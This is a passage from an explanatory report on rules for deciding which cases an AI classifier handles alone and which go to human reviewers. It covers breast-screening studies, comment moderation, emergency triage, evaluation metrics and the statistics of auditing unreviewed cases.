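To learn a difference rule, a clinic needs cases with both a doctor's answer and a reference label, and it can run the machine on them at any time. Smaller differences take more cases to detect. Suppose human and machine mistakes are independent within each group of the 1,000-case pile. With 100 labelled cases from group C, the estimated difference would be 35 percentage points with a standard error of about 5, so the clinic could be sure that doctors do better there. In group B, the difference is only two points, and reducing the standard error to one point would take about 4,100 cases.

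A clinic can therefore find a large blind spot with a modest record, and it loses little by misjudging group B. As with machine errors, it is hard to learn which features define the groups. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* proves an upper limit on the extra errors from a learned rule. Halving the part of that limit due to having too few labels can take up to 16 times as many labelled cases. The limit covers the worst case, so the extra errors may fall much faster in practice.

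### Reviewers who stay the same

All of these studies used simulated experts, other models or answers that people had already given, so none of them shows whether reviewers stay as accurate once a rule starts choosing their cases. The experiments on deferred photographs and simulated patients give reason to doubt that reviewers do.

Staff changes are a particular problem for joint training. If a classifier has learned to leave group C to a doctor who recognises the unusual feature, it may be very inaccurate on those cases. When that doctor leaves, the clinic may have to retrain both the classifier and the rule. In Okati and colleagues' 72-point example, using the ordinary model's triage rule with the jointly trained model more than cancelled the gain from joint training. A clinic that had instead fitted a rule to a finished classifier could keep the classifier, but would need new paired labels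 and a new small network.

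## What have mammography and content moderation shown?

In breast cancer screening and comment moderation, people face huge numbers of cases, nearly all of them negative. Fewer than one screening mammogram in 100 shows cancer, and in a large collection of comments from news sites, about one in 40 is toxic. Researchers have tested several triage rules on such cases, mostly by applying them to old records.

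### Letting the AI decide only when it is certain

In the Dutch screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes how Verboom and colleagues worked out what would have happened if an AI system had read some of them alone. They used 41,469 exams from 2003 to 2018, covering 15,522 women, and set the cut-offs on half of the women and tested them on the other half.

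The AI gives each exam a probability of malignancy and a measure of uncertainty. If the uncertainty is low, the AI alone decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. If it is high, two radiologists read the exam as usual.

| | Two radiologists read everything | AI decides when certain |
|---|---|---|
| Exams that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% |
| Recalls per 1,000 exams | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 exams | 6.7 | 6.6 |

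The researchers compared eight uncertainty measures, according to The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading*. The best was the entropy of the average probability of malignancy in the most suspicious region of the breast. This entropy is 0.47 bits when the average is 0.1 or 0.9 and peaks at 1 bit when the average is 0.5. With only two outcomes, simpler measures would rank the exams the same way, so which probability is used matters more than the formula. Verboom warns that the exam's overall score is not always a good guide to certainty, because deep networks tend to be overconfident.

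The exams of three women with cancer show how the rule works. The AI gave them scores of 30, 40 and 44, all too low for a recall. The entropies were 0.57, 0.86 and 0.98, so the rule would have sent the second and third exams to radiologists. The first counted as certain, so the AI would have missed an early, non-invasive cancer. This was the only cancer found at screening that it would have missed under the rule. The cancer was also hard for people to detect, as one of the two radiologists had seen nothing suspicious.

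The AI was much better at telling cancers from healthy breasts when it was certain. The chance that it scored a random exam with cancer above a random healthy exam was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it was uncertain. Even on the certain exams, it caught 85.4% of cancers, slightly fewer than the 88.9% caught by two radiologists.

The AI alone would have made 19% of the recall decisions, or about 4.5 per 1,000 exams. Based on the published rates, roughly seven in ten of these women had cancer, compared with fewer than three in ten of all the women recalled. Still, Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammography Practical Applications* quotes the researchers' suggestion that the AI work alone only on exams with a low probability of cancer and high certainty. If radiologists also read the exams the AI would have recalled,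 the share they read would rise only from 61.9% to about 62.4%.

### Learning from radiologists' past decisions

CoDoC, a system from Google, also uses an AI's score to decide whether to defer to a radiologist, but it learns from past cases where radiologists did better than the AI. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in 2023.

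CoDoC needs three facts about each past case: the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and whether the patient had the disease. From these it estimates, at each score, how deferring would change sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) and specificity. It defers when this sum is positive:

λ × (change in sensitivity) + (1−λ) × (change in specificity).

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a caught cancer matters relative to a correctly cleared woman. Here is an invented example in which the AI would clear everyone in both groups:

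| | Scores just below the cut-off | Very low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cancers | 4% | 1% |
| Share of all healthy women | 2% | 50% |
| Cancers here that radiologists catch | 75% | 30% |
| Healthy women here whom radiologists clear | 90% | 97% |
| Change in sensitivity if deferred | +3 points | +0.3 points |
| Change in specificity if deferred | −0.2 points | −1.5 points |

With λ at 0.5, the sums are 1.4 and −0.6, so CoDoC would defer the first group and keep the second. Few past cases share any exact score, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. The smoothing made little difference with large datasets, where searching for the best pair of score limits gave nearly identical results. It helped on a smaller American dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from.

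CoDoC is therefore a difference rule whose only input is the AI's score. A hospital can add it to a commercial product without retraining the product or having access to its internals. But it treats two mammograms with the same score the same way, even if radiologists would read one of them much more accurately. For women over 70 in the British data, the AI cleared significantly fewer healthy women than the radiologist did. CoDoC deferred more of these exams, even though age wasn't an input, but it recovered only part of the loss.

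The main British test used exams of 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. The AI decided about two thirds of the exams, and CoDoC deferred the rest to the usual two readers. This combination matched the sensitivity of double reading with 25% fewer false positives, and it cut clinicians' work by 66%, from 2.1 readings per case to 0.7. The fall in false positives would be closer to a fifth if calculated from the preprint's specificities, which were 96.1% for the readers and 96.9% for CoDoC.

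Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that check chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using data on 23,954 people in Dhaka. All five systems were more accurate than the radiologists. CoDoC improved three of them, raising specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without reducing sensitivity, but it did not improve the two best.

To find out whether a better rule could have helped those two systems, the researchers gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases themselves. They also let it defer cases in up to ten separate score ranges. Even then, it barely improved on the AI alone. No rule based only on these systems' scores could have done much better, although one that also used the X-ray might have. A clinic with enough past cases could run the same check before paying for any reviews.

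### Why the Dutch and British figures can't be ranked

It would be easy to conclude that CoDoC is the better rule, because it saved 66% of the radiologists' work and Verboom's rule saved 38%. However, the two studies differ in almost everything besides the rule:

| | Verboom and colleagues | CoDoC, British test |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls per 1,000 under double reading | 24 | 48 |
| Cancers counted | Found at screening or before the next screening | Confirmed within 39 months |
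| Measure of work | Share of exams read | Readings per case |
| Main result | Same recalls and detection, less work | Fewer false positives, less work |

The British readers recalled twice as many women, so there were more false alarms for a machine to remove. The AI systems also differed, and a more accurate one can take over more exams under any rule. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools studies from 2015 to 2025 and estimates that a system's AUC in a new programme could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. In an interview with AJMC (2025), Verboom doubted that her numbers would carry over to other countries.

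Neither study compared the two rules fairly, with the same AI scores, exams and number of readings, so neither shows whether using the radiologists' records improved the choice of exams. CoDoC did better than double reading and the AI alone, but a plain uncertainty rule might have achieved most of those gains.

Both studies also reused decisions that radiologists had made in ordinary screening, but the experiments on deferred photographs and simulated patients suggest that people may work differently under triage. The cut-offs may not stay suitable over time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI on 9,266 current cases at 12 British sites, they found a distribution shift and had to reset the cut-offs.

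### Triage by cancer risk

The strongest evidence from real screening concerns triage by risk. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, one radiologist read exams with a low risk score and two read those with a high score. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

Screening with AI support cut the reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, gave the trial's final results in January 2026. They counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, which include those that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the group screened with AI support and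 1.76 in the group screened without it. The trial showed that AI support didn't raise this rate by more than 20%, but the apparent reduction could be due to chance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

MASAI provides little evidence about which exams a machine could handle alone, because at least one radiologist read every exam. The marks on the images may also have contributed more than the triage to the extra cancers detected.

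A Spanish study went further and left low-risk exams unread. Radiologists read only about a third of the exams, Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000, but recalls rose by 14.8%, which exceeded the study's limit.

Ranking by risk and ranking by uncertainty give mostly the same order when disease is rare, because few women have a chance of cancer above 0.5. For example, ranking four exams by risk might give the order 0.97, 0.30, 0.02 and 0.001. Ranking them by uncertainty, m(1−m), only moves the 0.97 exam down to second place, just ahead of the 0.02 exam.

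The two rules therefore differ in practice on the most suspicious exams. Radiologists read these exams under a risk rule, but the AI may recall the women by itself under an uncertainty rule. In the Dutch results, cancer was about as common among exams the AI handled alone (9.8 per 1,000) as among those it deferred (8.6 per 1,000), because the first group included the most obvious cancers.

### The nearest thing to a prospective test

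*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 461,818 women in Germany in which 119 radiologists used an AI system. The system tagged exams as normal when it was confident there was no cancer, and left uncertain exams untagged. It showed an alert when it was confident that an exam was suspicious but the radiologist had called it normal. Radiologists still read every exam, so the study tested advice based on confidence rather than an uncertainty rule that leaves cases to the machine.

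Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with the AI and 5.7 without it, while recalls were about the same. They chose for each exam whether to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments didn't remove. Some of the most useful reviews followed the AI's alerts. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and went on to find 204 cancers, about one for every 11 alerts. A rule that sends people only the cases where the AI is uncertain would not have prompted these reviews, even though the AI was right about the 204 cancers and the error was the radiologist's.

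The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the 56.7% of exams tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. In the AI group, only 20 of the 1,679 cancers were in exams tagged as normal.

That count may be too low. Radiologists using the AI spent an average of 39 seconds on exams tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. They found cancer in 13 of every 100,000 exams tagged as normal, compared with 23 in the control group, where radiologists couldn't see the tags. The gap could be due to chance, the radiologists' choice of exams, or the tag making them look less carefully.

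England began a much larger trial, EDITH, in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). AI will replace the second reader in one group and be used for triage in another, while a third group will have standard double reading, according to the trial's ISRCTN entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*.

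### Uncertain comments or toxic ones?

Online platforms commonly use a model to score comments for toxicity and have moderators review the highest scores. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared this with reviewing the comments whose scores were closest to 0.5. The researchers trained models on Wikipedia discussions and tested them on other Wikipedia discussions and on comments from about 50 news sites. Moderators could review between 0.1% and 20% of the comments.

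No moderators took part. The researchers assumed that every reviewed comment got the correct label, and defined two measures:

- *Review efficiency* is the share of reviewed comments that the model had labelled wrongly.
- *Collaborative accuracy* is the share of all comments with the right label after review.

The two are linked:

collaborative accuracy = model's accuracy + (share reviewed × review efficiency).

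If a model is right on 92% of comments and moderators review 10% with an efficiency of 40%, accuracy rises to 96%.

A model that called every news comment harmless would be right about 97.5% of the time, so the researchers preferred a third measure, the chance that the combined system scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. By this measure, reviewing uncertain comments was better at every budget. On Wikipedia comments, it also made more difference than any change to the model.

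The result was less consistent for plain accuracy. On Wikipedia comments, reviewing those with the highest toxicity scores worked better than reviewing the most uncertain ones once moderators could review more than about 10%. On news comments, the same was true from 5% for models with standard training, but reviewing the most uncertain comments still worked better for models trained with a method designed for rare labels. The researchers point out that the models raised many false alarms. If moderators can review enough comments by toxicity score, they check every comment that the model calls toxic. This includes false alarms with scores near 1, which they would reach late if they started with the most uncertain comments.

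A platform may also have reasons other than finding errors to review toxic comments. If only a moderator can remove a comment, the most toxic ones need a review even when the model is certainly right. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest sending moderators a mixture of these comments and ones chosen to find errors.

### When the moderator makes mistakes

Assuming a perfect moderator favours the uncertainty rule, because it removes the main objection to it: people may also struggle with the comments that confuse the model. The formula is easy to extend. Suppose that moderators are wrong on a share e of the comments they review, whether or not the model was right. They correct most of the model's mistakes but spoil some of its correct labels, and the result is

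collaborative accuracy = model's accuracy + share reviewed × (review efficiency − e).

In the example above, moderators who are wrong 20% of the time would raise accuracy to 94% instead of 96%. If they were wrong 40% of the time, their reviews would not raise accuracy at all.

Averaged over the whole search for mistakes, the standard model's review efficiency was about 41% on Wikipedia comments and 36% on news comments. In the 2025 fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people without AI help were wrong on about 36% of the statements that GPT-4o was uncertain about. Judging facts is a different task from judging toxicity, and trained moderators may do much better. But if moderators were wrong that often, reviewing uncertain comments would gain almost nothing on average. The comparison between selecting comments by uncertainty and by toxicity needs to be repeated with real moderators,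 because their mistakes could change which rule works better.

### Emergency patients and unequal mistakes

Emergency department staff assign each patient one of five urgency levels. Underestimating urgency can delay vital treatment, while overestimating it mainly wastes resources. In *CRS-Triage*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts the level and defers some patients for further assessment. The penalty for a mistake grows with the number of levels it is off by, and underestimating urgency counts three times as much as overestimating it.

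The model makes one prediction from measurements such as pulse and blood pressure, and another from the short text describing the complaint. Its confidence score depends on how complete the measurements are, how informative the text is, how well the two predictions agree and how much more probable the top level is than the next. During training, the model learns to give low confidence to patients with a high expected penalty.

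The researchers tested the score on two collections of hospital records, the larger of which covers 418,100 visits. These are the average penalties on the patients the model kept:

| | Larger collection | Smaller collection |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 0.406 | 0.458 |
| Defer the 20% with the lowest top probability | 0.315 | 0.365 |
| Defer the 20% with the highest estimated penalty | 0.239 | 0.283 |
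| Defer the 20% with the lowest CRS-Triage confidence | 0.208 | 0.247 |

All four rows use the same predictions, so the differences come from the choice of patients. Estimating the penalty, instead of just the chance of a mistake, achieved about 70% of the improvement over plain confidence. This is the same idea as ranking eye photographs by the expected penalty for the machine's label, and a hospital could try it without building a new confidence score.

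The penalty also changed the model's predictions. With equal penalties, the model underestimated urgency for 13.0% of patients in the larger collection and overestimated it for 12.6%. These figures were 9.6% and 15.1% with the threefold penalty, and 8.0% and 18.5% with a fivefold penalty. Much of the protection against dangerous mistakes therefore came from labelling patients more cautiously, before any were deferred.

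Qiang and colleagues counted penalties only on the patients that the model kept. If the deferred patients are the ones nurses and doctors tend to underestimate, the total penalty could fall much less than the penalty in the table. The 20% who wait for further assessment may include some whom the delay would harm.

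## How should competing review rules be tested?

The emergency department study counted penalties only for patients the model didn't refer to a human, and the comment moderation study assumed that moderators never made mistakes. Choices like these can determine which rule appears to perform best. A clinic wants to know which rule leaves the fewest wrong labels after its own staff have reviewed cases, but the most common measures don't show this.

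### A better ranking can leave more errors

In the 1,000-case pile, the rule that is best at finding the machine's mistakes doesn't leave the fewest errors. Each rule here has 200 reviews:

| Triage rule | Ranking quality (AUROC) | Errors in the 800 unreviewed cases | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty rule | 0.81 | 71 | 127 |
| Perfect machine-error rule | 0.84 | 61 | 94 |
| Perfect difference rule | 0.83 | 66 | 76 |

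The difference rule has a lower AUROC than the machine-error rule because it ranks group D ahead of group B, even though the machine is wrong more often in group B. Reversing that order would raise its AUROC but add 18 errors.

AUROC also measures the whole ranking, although the review budget covers only the top-ranked cases. Jaeger and colleagues point out that, because AUROC ignores how many mistakes the machine makes, a method can raise its score by making the classifier worse, if the extra mistakes are easy to detect.

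Calibration is even less closely related to the final errors. For example, correcting GPT-4.1's overconfidence greatly reduced its calibration error but barely changed how well its confidence separated its mistakes from its correct answers.

### Which question each measure answers

A *risk–coverage curve* plots the error rate among the answers the machine keeps against the share it keeps (its coverage). The area under the curve (AURC) averages that error rate across coverage levels. Jaeger and colleagues used AURC to compare softmax confidence with ConfidNet, and recommended it as the main measure in this field because it reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well its confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones.

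Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), a team that included some of the same researchers, later showed in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives far too much weight to mistakes at the very top of the confidence ranking. When the machine keeps only a handful of answers, one mistake among them produces a very high error rate. Among 1,000 answers, a mistake on the most confident one adds about 11 times as much to AURC as a mistake in the middle of the ranking.

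Their replacement, AUGRC, divides the unreviewed mistakes by all cases instead of only the kept ones, so the top mistake counts about twice as much as the middle one. If a is the machine's accuracy,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

For the ten invented photographs, the accuracy a is 0.6 and the AUROC is 0.92, so on average over all review budgets, 10% of the photographs are misclassified and not reviewed. The average would be 20% with a random review order and 8% with a perfect one.

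When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, a method with a less accurate classifier and a worse confidence ranking got the better AURC. The method that should have won made 446 mistakes, four of them among its most confident answers. Those four images were ambiguous or had the wrong reference label, so the method's worse AURC was partly due to errors in the labels.

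Neither area accounts for the reviewers' accuracy. A deferral curve does, provided it uses real human labels. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) splits the gain in overall accuracy into the same two factors as the moderation formula: the share of cases reviewed, and people's lead in accuracy over the machine on those cases. With the difference rule in the 1,000-case pile, the gain is 20% of 27.5 percentage points, or 5.5 points. The second factor shows whether reviews help, which can be hard to see from the overall gain when few cases are reviewed. With the best of seven methods for sorting tweets, people were 29.5 points more accurate than the machine on the 10% they reviewed, so overall accuracy rose by about 3 points. On galaxy images, their lead on the reviewed 10% was 9.6 points, which could be due to chance given how many comparisons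 the researchers made. When people reviewed more than about 30% of the galaxy images, they were less accurate than the machine on those they reviewed.

| Measure | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for errors | How often does a wrong answer rank above a right one? | Machine's accuracy, budget, reviewers |
| Risk–coverage curve | What share of the kept answers is wrong at each budget? | What happens to reviewed cases |
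| AURC or AUGRC | How bad are the unreviewed errors, averaged over all budgets? | The actual budget, reviewers |
| Deferral curve with human labels | How many final labels are wrong at each budget? | Changes in how people work under the rule |

### How the sample and the workload can change the verdict

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tested systems that predict whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, read the facts of each case. One version used the model's overall probability as the prediction, while the other had the model score each paragraph and combined the scores with a statistical pipeline. Each system then decided some cases and sent the rest for human review.

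The two versions were about equally good at ranking cases by the likelihood of a violation (an AUROC of 0.83 for Opus alone and 0.82 with the pipeline), but their triage results look very different:

| | Opus alone | Opus with pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent for review | 49% | 79% |
| Share of mistakes sent for review | 69% | 87% |
| Unreviewed mistakes, as a share of all cases | 7.3% | 4.7% |
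| Unreviewed mistakes, as a share of cases settled by machine | 14% | 22% |

Fewer mistakes escaped review with the pipeline than with Opus alone, and Saka concludes that the pipeline is safer. But the pipeline sent 79% of cases for review, far more than Opus alone did, and a random 79% of cases would have contained about 79% of its mistakes. The share of mistakes caught was 8 percentage points higher than random choice would have achieved for the pipeline, and 19 points higher for Opus alone. Saka's figures also imply that the pipeline mislabeled about 35% of cases, compared with 23% for Opus alone, so it had more mistakes to catch. A fair comparison would send the same number of cases for review under both versions.

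Results also depend on the share of cases with a violation. The table covers 200 cases, half of them with a violation, but 89.8% of the full set of 1,000 had one. Always answering "violation" would be right 50% of the time on the balanced sample and about 90% of the time on the full set. On the balanced sample, the pipeline's calibration error was 0.457, compared with 0.158 for Opus alone, because the pipeline's formula assumed the 90% rate.

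On the full set, a tuned pipeline was right on 96.8% of the cases it settled. An untuned one was right on 85.9% of the cases it settled, which is lower than the accuracy of always answering "violation" on the whole set. The tuned version again settled fewer cases (14%, compared with 29%), and both used word counts instead of a language model. The result therefore can't show whether tuning would make the pipeline better than Opus alone. No lawyers reviewed any cases in either test.

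### A fair test

A fair test changes only which cases people review. Each rule ranks the same cases, with the same machine labels and the same number of reviews. The comparison should include random choice and a rule that uses only predicted machine error. Without them, researchers can't tell which part of a rule based on the difference between predicted machine and human error is helping. Researchers set any cut-offs using cases outside the test set. People label every test case, even those no rule would select, so the same labels can be used to evaluate any rule at any number of reviews.

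Two rules with the same budget usually choose many of the same cases, and these shared cases don't affect the comparison. In the 1,000-case pile, the machine-error and difference rules both review group C. They differ only on 100 cases from B and 100 from D. On each of these 200 cases, a review scores +1 if it would correct the machine, −1 if it would replace a correct label with a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The expected total is 20 for D and 2 for B, which accounts for the full 18-error difference between the rules.

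If human and machine mistakes are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 8, so the 95% margin is about ±16 errors. This means 1,000 fully labelled cases are barely enough to separate these two rules. Testing each rule on a different set of 1,000 would raise the standard error to about 11, and the researchers would need twice as many cases in each set to regain the lost precision.

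Results can also vary by chance from one training run to the next. In the 2019 eye study, one run in three reversed a result. Traub and colleagues trained most of their models five times and redrew the test cases 500 times. Redrawing the cases shows how much a result depends on which patients are in the test, but only retraining shows how much it depends on the training run. Palomba and colleagues trained each system once because they wanted to evaluate particular systems already in use. A clinic can evaluate a finished product the same way, but a single run is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

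Labels collected from people before a rule is in use may also overstate how well they will do under it. Jabbour and colleagues found this with clinicians who knew that the AI had deferred. The mix of cases can have a similar effect. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested an uncertainty rule, a difference rule and a jointly trained rule on chest X-rays. About 3% of the X-rays in the training set showed a collapsed lung. When people reviewed 10% of the X-rays, the rules sent them between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

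Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. The images came from the same collection for everyone, but the mix varied:

| Share of smooth galaxies in the list | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on smooth galaxies | 79% | 72% | 62% |

People did worst on whichever type was most common. The researchers suggest that after a long run of the same answer, people expected a change and wrongly switched their answer. Participants got no feedback and weren't told the mix, so trained staff who know what to expect may do better. Still, human labels collected on a balanced list would have overstated accuracy on the 90% list by 10 percentage points. So once the labelled test has narrowed the choice, the clinic should randomly assign reviewers to lists chosen by the remaining rules and compare their actual results.

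### Zero errors found

Suppose a test finds no mistakes in 700 cases that the machine handled alone. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1−p)⁷⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.43%. The test therefore rules out only error rates above 0.43%, at 95% confidence. A clinic that automates 100,000 similar cases a year could still have about 430 mistakes.

After n cases without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the *rule of three*. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. The limit is much higher for small groups. If only 50 of the 700 patients were over 80, the machine could be wrong on up to 5.8% of patients that age.

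Saka's tuned pipeline had this problem with the rare cases in which the court found no violation. The procedure was supposed to keep errors on each type of case below a set limit with 95% confidence. Errors on the rare type exceeded the limit in 46% of repeated tests, even when the procedure used the full 1,000 cases.

### Errors that disappear from the record

Once a clinic starts using a review rule, doctors label only the cases the rule sends them, so the clinic stops collecting the labels it needs to check the rule. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general form of this difficulty, known as the selective labels problem, in which the data for judging a new decision system come from the system it would replace.

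If the uncertainty rule selects cases from the 1,000-case pile, doctors review only group B. They record 60 machine mistakes in 200 cases, an error rate of 30%, while the machine's error rate across all 1,000 cases is 13.1%. They record none of the 71 mistakes in the other groups, including the 40 confident errors in group C.

A machine-error predictor trained on these records has no examples from group C. If the clinic fills the gap by counting every unreviewed answer as right, the predictor learns to expect no machine errors in group C, and each round of retraining repeats the mistake.

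Sometimes the correct answer becomes known later without a review, for example when an untreated disease causes symptoms. Palomba and colleagues use such outcomes to compare the machine's accuracy on cases it only just kept with people's accuracy on cases they only just received. If both accuracies change smoothly with the triage score, the gap at the cut-off is the benefit of reviewing cases there. The method needs a lot of data, and most of its estimates on real datasets were too imprecise to rule out zero benefit. It also can't measure the benefit of reviewing confident errors far from the cut-off.

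### Auditing the cases that nobody reviews

A direct way to estimate how many mistakes a review rule misses is to check a random sample of the cases the machine handles alone. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 cases and doctors review 1,000 of them. They also audit a random 200 of the other 9,000 and find four mistakes. The estimated error rate is 2%, which implies about 180 mistakes among the 9,000, including the four already found.

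That estimate is rough. The exact 95% interval for 4 in 200 is 0.55% to 5.04%, or about 50 to 450 mistakes. Auditing 800 cases and finding 16 mistakes would give the same estimate with an interval of about 100 to 290. The clinic has to take the time for auditing from its ordinary reviews, which find more mistakes per hour but can't show how many remain.

An audit can use the machine's confidence without trusting it. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, divide the answers into confidence bands and audit a random sample from each:

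estimated accuracy = sum over bands of (band's share of all answers × share right in its sample).

The weights correct for auditing some bands more heavily than others. Choi and colleagues simulated such audits with GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions, of which 80.5% were right. With 200 audits, the typical error of the estimate was 2.5 percentage points when each band's sample was proportional to its size. It was 4.6 points when every band had the same number of audits, because most answers were in the highest band, which got too few audits. A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so using bands improves the estimate only a little even if the clinic divides its audits well, and can make it worse if the clinic divides them badly.

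Using a language model as the auditor is less promising, because people must first measure how often it approves wrong answers and rejects right ones. Even under favourable assumptions, this approach needed fewer human labels than a direct audit for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on the text questions, and for none on questions with images.

### When the auditors are wrong

Auditors' own mistakes can distort the estimate badly when machine errors are rare. Choi and colleagues give a correction, which we can write in terms of errors. Let d be the chance that an auditor marks a wrong answer as wrong, and f the chance that an auditor marks a right answer as wrong. Then

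true error rate = (share marked wrong − f) ÷ (d − f).

In the audit above, auditors marked 2% of answers wrong:

| d | f | Corrected error rate | Estimated mistakes in 9,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2.0% | 180 |
| 80% | 0% | 2.5% | 225 |
| 90% | 1% | 1.1% | 101 |
| 90% | 2% | 0% | 0 |

A false-alarm rate of 1% would nearly halve the estimate, and a rate of 2% would explain every mistake found. The clinic would also have to estimate this rate, f. If auditors wrongly rejected 3 of 300 answers known to be right, f could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, a range too wide for a useful correction.

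A panel can deal with false alarms more easily by rechecking the four answers that the auditors marked wrong. Finding the mistakes that auditors missed is harder, because the panel would have to recheck a sample of the 196 answers they accepted. Choi and colleagues derived the correction but didn't test it with human auditors. The correction also assumes that auditors are equally reliable in every confidence band, which is more plausible if they label each case without seeing the machine's answer or its confidence.

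### Checking each group separately

A rule can raise average accuracy and still fail some patients. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets on which classifiers had learned misleading shortcuts. In one, a classifier had to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so the classifier could learn to rely on the tube and miss patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to need a diagnosis.

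On all five datasets, average accuracy on the kept answers rose as the model withheld more of its uncertain answers. Accuracy in the lowest-accuracy groups rose less or fell. When a model that compares pairs of sentences kept only the most confident half of its answers, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but from 65% to 75% in the worst. On photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell steadily as the model kept fewer answers.

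Suppose each right answer is scored as its confidence and each wrong answer as the negative of its confidence. In each of two groups, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, with an average of 0.25 in the first group and −0.25 in the second. The machine is right on 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. If it keeps only answers with a confidence above 1, its accuracy rises to 68% in the first group and falls to 32% in the second. Wrong answers in the second group tend to be more confident than right ones, so leaving out uncertain answers removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

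Jones and colleagues largely avoided the problem by training classifiers to be about equally accurate in every group, which requires knowing each training case's group. Their figures cover only the answers that the machine kept, so a clinic also needs to count the errors that remain in each group after review. Palomba and colleagues did this for X-rays. When people reviewed 20% of the X-rays, they were 26 percentage points more accurate than the machine on the reviewed X-rays of men. The gain for women was smaller and could have been due to chance. The researchers conclude that the system benefits men but not women, which goes further than the evidence because they didn't report a test of the difference between the two gains.

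### Testing again after a change

A review rule that does better than another on one set of cases can do worse on a different set. In Jaeger and colleagues' tests on tissue images, a method that gave the classifier an extra "abstain" option during training had an average error of 0.4% on the kept answers, compared with 1.0% for plain confidence. On tissue images unlike those in training, its error was 21.8%, compared with 14.3% for plain confidence.

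Which parts of the test the clinic has to repeat depends on what has changed. After a model update, it can run the new model on stored cases that already have human and reference labels. New reviewers can label some of the same cases, mixed into their normal work. If the camera or patient population changes, the clinic has to collect and label new cases, because the stored ones no longer represent those the machine receives.

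Some changes happen without anyone noticing, so the random audit has to continue, but small audits are slow to reveal them. Suppose the clinic audits 200 unreviewed cases a month, the usual error rate is 2%, and the clinic investigates whenever it finds eight or more mistakes. It would have a false alarm in about 5% of normal months. If the error rate doubled to 4%, the clinic would detect the increase in the first month only about 55% of the time.
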